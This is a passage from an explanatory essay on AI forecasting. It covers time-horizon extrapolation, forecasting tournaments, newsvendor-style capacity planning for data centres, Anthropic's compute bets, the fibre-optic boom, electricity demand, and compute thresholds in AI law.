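This never exceeds 45 months, however large n becomes, so the curve reaches an infinite horizon within that time from any starting horizon.

Lifland's central requirement was a horizon of ten years. At 2,000 working hours a year, reaching it from 15 minutes takes about 16 doublings, or 37 months. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter, would take about 52 doublings but only 45 months. The starting ability of AI, which researchers can measure, therefore hardly affects the date. The assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last has a much larger effect. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, reaching the same target from 15 minutes takes 73 months.

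These figures show where the model's dates come from, but they aren't its published forecasts, because the full model has other parts, including a separate speed-up from AI helping with research. The starting value and the first doubling time come from extrapolating METR's data. The 10% is a judgement, supported partly by an analogy with people, who may find it easier to move from one-month to two-month tasks than from one-day to two-day tasks.

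Accuracy in the first year can't justify that judgement. After 12 months, the accelerating curve has multiplied the horizon by 7.7 and a steady 4.5-month doubling has multiplied it by 6.3, a difference much smaller than METR's error bars. A forecaster using either curve would have looked about equally accurate at that point, even though the two curves give dates three years apart.

Lifland changed parts of the model after early criticism, and the AI Futures Project replaced it in December 2025. The project's members pushed their forecasts later during 2025, then moved them earlier again in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports a further slight shortening.

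Some of this was extrapolation from new measurements, but Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought necessary for automating programming from three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

Metaculus users have also moved their dates for general AI later at times. These changes show how people respond to news, and forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes. But moving the date in either direction doesn't show whether a forecast is right, because the question is still open.

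### Can these results rank the two methods?

In the tournament, FRI tracked who was forecasting but let everyone choose a method. Superforecasters extended trends to forecast algorithmic progress, multiplied current costs to forecast spending, and relied on reversion to the mean when growth looked too fast. A team's median could combine all three methods. A proper comparison would require randomly assigning forecasters to use extrapolation or analogy on the same AI questions, and nobody has done this yet.

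The participants' direct forecasts of transformative AI didn't match their own inputs. Cotra's model gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 when it uses the superforecasters' medians. The median superforecaster gave 3.75% when asked directly, with transformative AI defined as annual world economic growth above 15%. They may have rejected the model's biological targets, or thought that such growth was unlikely even with very capable AI. In either case, an accurate spending forecast wouldn't have been enough to predict whether transformative AI would arrive by 2070.

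Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument, with incentives to share the best reasons, left each side's views on the main risks largely unchanged. Short-term accuracy hasn't settled the disagreement either, since the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between how well participants did on the resolved questions and how much long-term risk they expected.

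More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, but some will provide little evidence about which group forecasts better. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1, because both groups thought that outcome was much more likely.

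The record also overrepresents famous forecasts, such as Moravec's date and Cotra's median. *AI 2027* received so much attention partly because it was so dramatic, and nobody kept a list of the ordinary forecasts made in the same years. The tournament and the expert panel avoid this problem by fixing their questions in advance and scoring everyone, so their results are more useful than any collection of well-known successes and failures.

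The clearest pattern in those results is how much the choice of trend mattered. Superforecasters extended a few flat years of training costs, and Metaculus forecasters expected the growth rate of an unusual sample. Both forecasts were too low. The expert panel's median matched a doubling time that had probably already shortened. That forecast hasn't resolved, but by May 2026 METR had already measured a horizon only about 20 minutes short of it. The forecasters in the 2025 survey did better on most benchmarks, but they had recent scores and only had to predict a year ahead.

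## What should investors and planners do with these forecasts?

A company ordering a large data centre has to look further ahead than the one year covered by the 2025 survey, because it needs to know what demand will be when the building opens. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale site takes 2.1 years to build. If demand for computing power doubles every year, the company will need about 4 times today's capacity by then. If demand triples every year, it will need about 10 times. Planning for tripling instead of doubling therefore more than doubles the size of the project, and the company has to choose before anyone knows which growth rate is right.

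Even with a good central forecast, a company deciding how much to build still needs to know whether a shortage or a surplus would cost it more.

### The newsvendor rule

Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who has to buy her stock each morning before she knows how many customers will come. Each paper she is short costs her the profit on a sale, and each unsold paper costs her what she paid for it. Another paper is worth buying as long as

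chance of selling it × shortage cost > chance of not selling it × surplus cost

She should stop when the two sides are equal. At that point, the chance that her stock will cover demand is

shortage cost / (shortage cost + surplus cost)

If being one paper short costs three times as much as having one left over, the ratio is 3/4, so she should buy enough to meet demand on three days out of four. The rule requires a forecast of the whole range of possible demand, because she uses the ratio to choose a point in that range.

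Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave a simplified example on the Dwarkesh Podcast in which $50 billion of compute for serving customers brings in $150 billion of revenue. With these rough figures, a company loses $2 of profit for each dollar of compute that customers wanted but it didn't buy, and $1 for each dollar of compute that nobody uses, so the ratio is 2/(2 + 1), or 2/3.

Suppose the median forecast is that demand will grow 3x a year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between 1.5x and 6x (invented figures). If the same rate holds for two years, the median is 9 times today's demand, and the 80% range runs from about 2 to 36 times. The table shows how much each company should build, given this forecast.

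| Company | Shortage cost | Surplus cost | Quantile | Capacity to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can resell unused compute at half price | $2 | $0.50 | 80% | 22x |
| Has outside funding, can't resell | $2 | $1 | 67% | 14x |
| A surplus could bankrupt it | $2 | $8 | 20% | 3.6x |

The $8 is also invented and stands for the risk that a surplus destroys the whole business, which costs the owners far more than the idle chips. Two companies with the same forecast should therefore build amounts that differ by a factor of four.

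A small surplus of compute is harmless but a large one can bankrupt a company, so a fixed cost per dollar of surplus doesn't quite capture the risk. A vulnerable company may prefer to limit its chance of bankruptcy directly. In Amodei's example, a company spends as much on training and research as on serving customers. It therefore spends $2 in total for every dollar of compute meant for customers, and it earns $3 for every dollar of that compute they use. Without savings, it goes bankrupt if customers use less than two thirds of that compute. To keep the risk at 5% under the same forecast, it could build only 2.3 times today's capacity.

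Better forecasts would help the vulnerable company most. If the 80% range for annual growth were 2.5x to 3.6x, that company would build 7x instead of 3.6x under the newsvendor rule, while the company with outside funding would build 10x instead of 14x. But forecasts of AI revenue haven't been nearly that accurate. The median forecast for 2025, made less than a year ahead, was only about half of actual revenue.

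### Anthropic's plan for tenfold growth

Anthropic began 2026 with annualised revenue of about $10 billion, after growing roughly tenfold every year. At that rate, revenue would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Amodei said that if Anthropic bought $1 trillion a year of compute and revenue was only $800 billion, "no hedge on earth" could save it. Revenue would be just $250 billion if it grew 5x a year, and $100 billion if the 10x trend were delayed by a year. He therefore had Anthropic buy enough compute for what he called fairly strong growth, but not enough for another two years at 10x.

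He had been just as unsure about the nearer future. Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning* (2025) reports that in December he didn't know whether Anthropic would reach $20 billion or $50 billion in 2026.

According to *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Amodei told a conference in May that Anthropic had planned for 10x growth, but revenue and usage had grown at an annualised rate of 80x in the first quarter. This doesn't quite fit his earlier statement that the company hadn't bought enough compute for the full 10x, but on either account it had too little compute.

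Demand tripled in one quarter, which Epoch AI explains is equivalent to growth of about 80x a year. The plan was for 10x a year, or about 1.8x a quarter, so after three months demand was about 1.7 times the plan, not eight times.

That was still enough to make Anthropic tighten usage limits, and some customers said they were leaving. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes frequent outages and at least three occasions when attempts to free up capacity accidentally made Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, perform worse. Anthropic then rented Colossus 1, a data centre with 220,000 chips, from Elon Musk's company.

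A company that can rent capacity at short notice loses only the rental premium on each sale, instead of the whole profit. If that premium is 50%, the shortage cost in the example falls from $2 to $0.50, the ratio falls to 1/3, and the company should build 5.6x instead of 14x. But this works only if another company has built more than it needs. Musk's company had spare chips, but elsewhere the shortage had already raised the hourly price of renting AI chips by about 30% in 2026, according to Epoch.

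The 80x rate didn't last. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the prospectus for the company's share sale, Mowshowitz (2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. That growth is equivalent to 4.4x a year, which is extremely fast for a company of this size but well below the 10x Anthropic had planned for. The quarter's revenue annualises to $67 billion, already above the top of Amodei's December range. Extending the first-quarter growth rate for a year would have given a forecast of about $2.4 trillion.

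Anthropic has made much larger commitments. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) cites a tally of agreements worth up to $807 billion over the next decade, some of them conditional. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month from December under its deals with Musk's company alone, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). That is more than half of its third-quarter revenue. Most customers, by contrast, pay for what they use, and Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) points out that they can leave at any time.

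Outside funding has given Anthropic more room for error. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June. Anthropic's maximum commitments of $807 billion are about six times that total, so it matters a great deal how much of them the company could cancel.

### What the cloud companies are betting on

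The largest cloud companies have far more money, and they now plan to spend more in 2026 than they expected to in January. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks their guidance for capital spending that year, with Fitzgerald's own estimate for Microsoft's January figure. In October, Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because of delayed deliveries, which lowered the top of the combined range from $745 billion to $740 billion.

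| Company | Guidance in January | Guidance in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion | $170 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

In the third quarter these companies spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Chip performance per dollar improves by 1.49x a year, so if spending on chips rose in line with the total, they bought about 2.7 times as much new computing power as the year before. By budgeting this way, they are implicitly forecasting that demand will keep growing at roughly that rate.

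The four Big Tech companies have good reasons to build to a high quantile of the forecasts, since they are profitable and can rent spare chips to others. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said demand still exceeded supply. But the companies have less cash to spare. Fitzgerald calculates that their combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell 70% in a year. Alphabet, Google's parent, plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and Meta is considering raising $95 billion, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Alphabet's shares fell 13% in a day after its results, though slowing growth in search advertising was part of the reason.

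Companies can lose less on surplus capacity by committing in stages. About 35% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on data centres, which last 7 to 40 years, and 65% on servers and networking equipment, which last about six. A company could build the shell and secure the power first, then order most of the chips once it knows more about demand. If demand fell short, it would waste roughly $0.35 per dollar of planned capacity instead of $1. The ratio for the building then rises from 67% to 85%, and the company in the example should prepare space for 28 times today's capacity without committing to fill it.

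The cost of a surplus also depends on how long it lasts. If demand arrives a year late, chips bought too early lose about a third of their value as newer chips come out, and the building loses much less. If demand never arrives, investors lose nearly all their money.

### The fibre boom

That happened to many of the companies that laid fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. Executives at the telecom company WorldCom claimed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which implies growth of about 12.5x a year. The US Department of Commerce repeated the figure in 1998.

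Andrew Odlyzko and Kerry Coffman, researchers at AT&T, collected what traffic data they could find and concluded in 1998 that traffic was doubling only about once a year. The faster rate had been real, but only briefly. By Odlyzko's estimates, traffic on the main American networks rose from 16 terabytes a month at the end of 1994 to 1,500 at the end of 1996, nearly tenfold each year. It then took four years to reach 20,000–35,000. If traffic had doubled every 100 days from the end of 1996, it would have reached 37 million terabytes a month by the end of 2000, more than a thousand times the actual level.

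A hundred days is 3.3 months, almost the same as the 3.4-month doubling time OpenAI found for training compute in 2018. Both figures came from a short burst of growth, and many people kept quoting them after it ended.

Several companies laid cable for the same expected traffic, each hoping to win the customers. Meanwhile, new equipment greatly increased each cable's capacity by sending many colours of light through a single fibre. Most of the fibre sat unused for years, prices collapsed, and WorldCom and its competitor Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002.

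One important difference weakens the analogy between AI and fibre. Buyers are using the AI chips they have and paying more for them, whereas much of the fibre never carried traffic before the crash. But some of this demand isn't fully independent, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested in AI companies that rent their chips. Even a genuine shortage in 2026 would show only that companies ordered too little in 2024, not whether they are now ordering the right amount for 2028.

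If companies overbuild, the surplus will also be worth less than the unused fibre was, because chips bought for 2028 will be outdated within a few years. The fibre could still carry traffic many years later.

Investors and planners should measure use instead of relying on companies' claims about growth. Odlyzko's estimates of internet traffic were available years before the telecom crash. An investor in AI can watch chip rental prices, the share of installed chips in use and how much customers spend. A fall in rental prices while companies were still opening data centres would be an early sign of a glut.

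### Do cheaper algorithms reduce demand for chips?

Better AI algorithms are a close counterpart to the equipment that made fibre more efficient. In January 2025, investors briefly decided that such algorithms were bad for chipmakers. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's o1, Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January, losing nearly $600 billion in market value.

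DeepSeek had reported that the final training run for the underlying model, V3, took about 2.8 million chip-hours and cost $5.6 million. Llama 3.1 405B had taken 11 times as many chip-hours. The $5.6 million excluded earlier research and experiments, but the gain in efficiency was still large.

Whether such a gain lowers demand for chips depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices. Suppose a task comes to need G times less compute, and its price falls by the same factor. If the price elasticity of demand is e, customers buy G^e times as many tasks, so total demand for compute changes by a factor of

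G^(e − 1)

If efficiency rises tenfold, demand for chips halves at an elasticity of 0.7 and doubles at an elasticity of 1.3. Economists call the second case the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mentioned the paradox on the day the shares fell.

Events since then favour Nadella. Nvidia's shares had passed their old level by the end of June 2025. Capital spending at the four cloud companies rose from $113 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $207 billion a year later, according to Business Standard, and chips became more expensive to rent even as algorithms improved. These figures don't measure the elasticity of demand, though, because AI also became able to do new kinds of work, which customers would have paid for even if the old tasks had not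 become cheaper. Developers also tend to spend what they save on training on more ambitious models, which the superforecasters missed when they expected training costs to stay low.

This may not continue. Fibre became much cheaper to use, but traffic only doubled each year, which wasn't enough to fill the cables. Investors can therefore use a forecast of rapid algorithmic progress to help predict future capability, but not to predict whether chip demand will be higher or lower.

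### Electricity

Electricity planners face the same problem over longer periods, and customers who don't use AI may have to pay for the planners' mistakes. Planners can learn from a famous error in 1999, when Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the internet already used about 8% of American electricity and that the digital economy might use half of the supply within a decade. Jonathan Koomey and his colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the 8% figure was at least eight times too high. By 2010 data centres used around 2% of American electricity.

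The starting figure was wrong, and so was the assumption that electricity use would grow in step with computing. A 2020 study led by Eric Masanet found that the work done by the world's data centres increased about 6.5-fold between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose by only about 6%. Operators had moved work from small, inefficient server rooms to large sites and had left fewer machines idle. They can make most of those savings only once, so a planner in 2018 who extrapolated flat electricity use would have underestimated later demand.

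In April 2025 the IEA projected that data centres' electricity use would grow about 15% a year, from about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 to 945 in 2030. The 2030 total would be a little under 3% of the world's electricity use, or an average of 108 gigawatts.

In the podcast interview, Amodei roughly estimated that the industry was adding 10–15 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2026 and that the annual addition was tripling each year, which would bring it to about 300 gigawatts in 2029. A single year's construction would then be nearly three times the average power that the IEA expects all data centres to use in 2030. Data centres don't always run at full capacity, but that can't explain such a large gap. Amodei was extending a recent growth rate in his head, while the IEA also considered limits on equipment and grid connections. Given those limits, 300 gigawatts looks far too high. But year after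 year the IEA wrongly expected solar installations to stop growing, so planners shouldn't treat its central projection as a ceiling.

Some planners start from customers' requests instead. By late 2025, companies had asked to connect more than 200 gigawatts of large new loads, mostly data centres, to the main Texas grid, whose record peak demand was about 85 gigawatts. Developers often apply in several places for a single project and then build where they get power first, so the total counts some data centres more than once.

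Planners can use a base rate to correct for exaggerated power requests. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, found that data centres already connected were using only about half the power they had requested, and reduced its forecast accordingly. This applies Flyvbjerg's method for construction costs to electricity, with the advantage that the past and future cases come from the same queue. Projects that never open need a separate discount.

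Planners can also make speculative requests for power more expensive. A 2025 Texas law requires large customers to pay for connection studies and to disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state. In Ohio, the utility AEP began requiring new data centres to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less. Its list of requests then shrank from 30 gigawatts to 13. The rule gave AEP a better forecast than it could have made by analysing the original list. It also moved much of the cost of unused capacity from other customers to the companies requesting power.

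### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers depend on compute forecasts when they set a legal threshold in FLOP. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. California's law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP.

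A fixed compute threshold applies to more models as training compute grows. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the number of notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP, counting each training run once and leaving out later versions based on the same run.

| Scenario | Above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | about 30 | 235 |
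| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 |

The median scenario assumes past trends continue, with training compute growing 4.6x a year and the largest training cluster costing $200 billion by 2030. In the conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters they are already building and then stop increasing their investment. The number of models above a fixed threshold still grows sixfold in three years, because more developers reach it.

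Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning projected in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. A regulator that planned to examine a handful of models closely would need many more staff or a higher threshold. The Commission can change the threshold without a new act of parliament, which makes a forecasting error easier to correct.

Raising the threshold has a drawback, however, because algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability. If algorithms improve 3x a year, a result that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 takes about 4 × 10²³ FLOP in 2026. At the 16x a year that MIRI measured for developers catching up with existing models, it takes about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. A fixed threshold can therefore cover many models that are no longer unusual and miss some that are as capable as those it was meant to catch.

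Lawmakers could set the threshold relative to the largest training run instead. In Epoch's median scenario, only 11 new models in 2030 use more than a tenth of the record compute. A relative threshold would therefore be a manageable way to watch for new capabilities, which usually appear first in the largest models. It would be a poor way to control a known danger, since a model that can help someone make a weapon doesn't become safer when a competitor trains a larger one. For that, regulators need to test what models can do, using compute only to decide which to test first.

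Outsiders can no longer check these projections well, because developers have stopped publishing most of the necessary figures. A regulator can require developers to report these figures, and may soon be the only body able to maintain the trend data that its threshold relies on.

### Scenarios and triggers

In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use AI forecasts the way defence planners use scenarios. Planners prepare for a serious attack even if they think it unlikely, without waiting for everyone to agree on its probability. Language models drafted most of the review's text, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it.

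Sarma and colleagues treat trends in compute and investment as fairly robust signals and predictions of a specific year for AGI as weak ones. They therefore recommend preparing for several futures and naming in advance the observations that would make a government change its plans. Their examples include an AI system that can complete several-week software projects on its own and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

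AI may be close to both a time horizon of two working weeks and doing research without supervision. If the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach two working weeks around the start of 2027. By Anthropic's own rating, Claude already led 26% of the company's research in August, but people still supervise that work, so the figure doesn't quite measure unsupervised research.

A trigger is useful only if there is still time to act once it goes off. Suppose a government needs a year to prepare for a certain capability, and the time horizon doubles every four months. The horizon will grow eightfold during that year, so the trigger has to be set at an eighth of the level that causes concern:

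trigger level = level of concern / 2^(response time / doubling time)

With a doubling time of seven months, planners could set the trigger at about a third of that level. Even a government that avoids predicting dates has to extrapolate to decide when to start preparing.

Sarma and colleagues also recommend different triggers for different policies. They want security measures to be triggered before a model's release by what it can demonstrably do, and to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. Governments can adjust support for workers as job losses and wage changes appear in the data, but they have to create the benefit and retraining systems years earlier. Research and the training of experts should continue whatever the forecast, because stopping and restarting them is expensive.

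People often justify early preparation by saying that being unprepared would be much worse than preparing too soon. In newsvendor terms, this describes the shortage cost but gives little information about the surplus cost. Sarma and colleagues list some harms of acting too early, such as rules that only large companies can afford to follow and research that never gets done. They note that the argument, taken to extremes, could justify almost any precaution. It works best for measures that are cheap and useful in any case, such as hiring people who can test AI systems. For an expensive or restrictive measure, a government needs at least a rough estimate of both costs.

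They also suggest asking forecasters conditional questions. For example, a minister choosing between thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP can use forecasts of how many models would exceed each one. If she knows only that some event has a 20% chance, she can't tell whether a policy would change that chance.

### Matching the method to the decision

The right forecasting method depends mostly on how far ahead investors and planners need to forecast and whether they can reverse the decision. Which part of the forecast range they should plan for then depends on whether an overestimate or an underestimate would do more harm.

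| Decision | Looks ahead | Reversible? | Forecast to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering chips | About a year | Partly, by renting them out | Recent trend in use and prices, with its past errors |
| Building a data centre | 2–5 years | Only in stages | Trends in demand, checked against power, chips and money |
| Building power plants and lines | 5–40 years | Hardly | Several growth rates, plus base rates for cancelled projects and past booms |
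| Setting a compute threshold | Until the next review | Yes | Projected model counts, updated every year |
| Preparing for dangerous capabilities | Unknown | Mostly | The early end of the range, with triggers |

Chip buyers can reasonably start from last year's growth rate, because they can correct even a large error with their next order. Someone planning a power plant around a single growth rate can be wrong by a factor of ten before the plant is halfway through its life. Planners would do better to compare outcomes at several rates and ask who would pay if the data centres closed. The history of fibre shows how badly a boom can end, but planners can't use it to predict when this one will end.

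She should also ask whether waiting would improve the forecast. Another year of data will help a great deal if the decision depends on whether demand is growing 2x or 3x a year, and it may be worth paying to keep a site and a grid connection available in the meantime. But if the decision depends on whether AI will spread like electricity or grow the economy like the industrial revolution, people will probably still favor the same analogies a year from now. In that case she might as well decide now and choose the option that would do least harm if her analogy turns out to be wrong.
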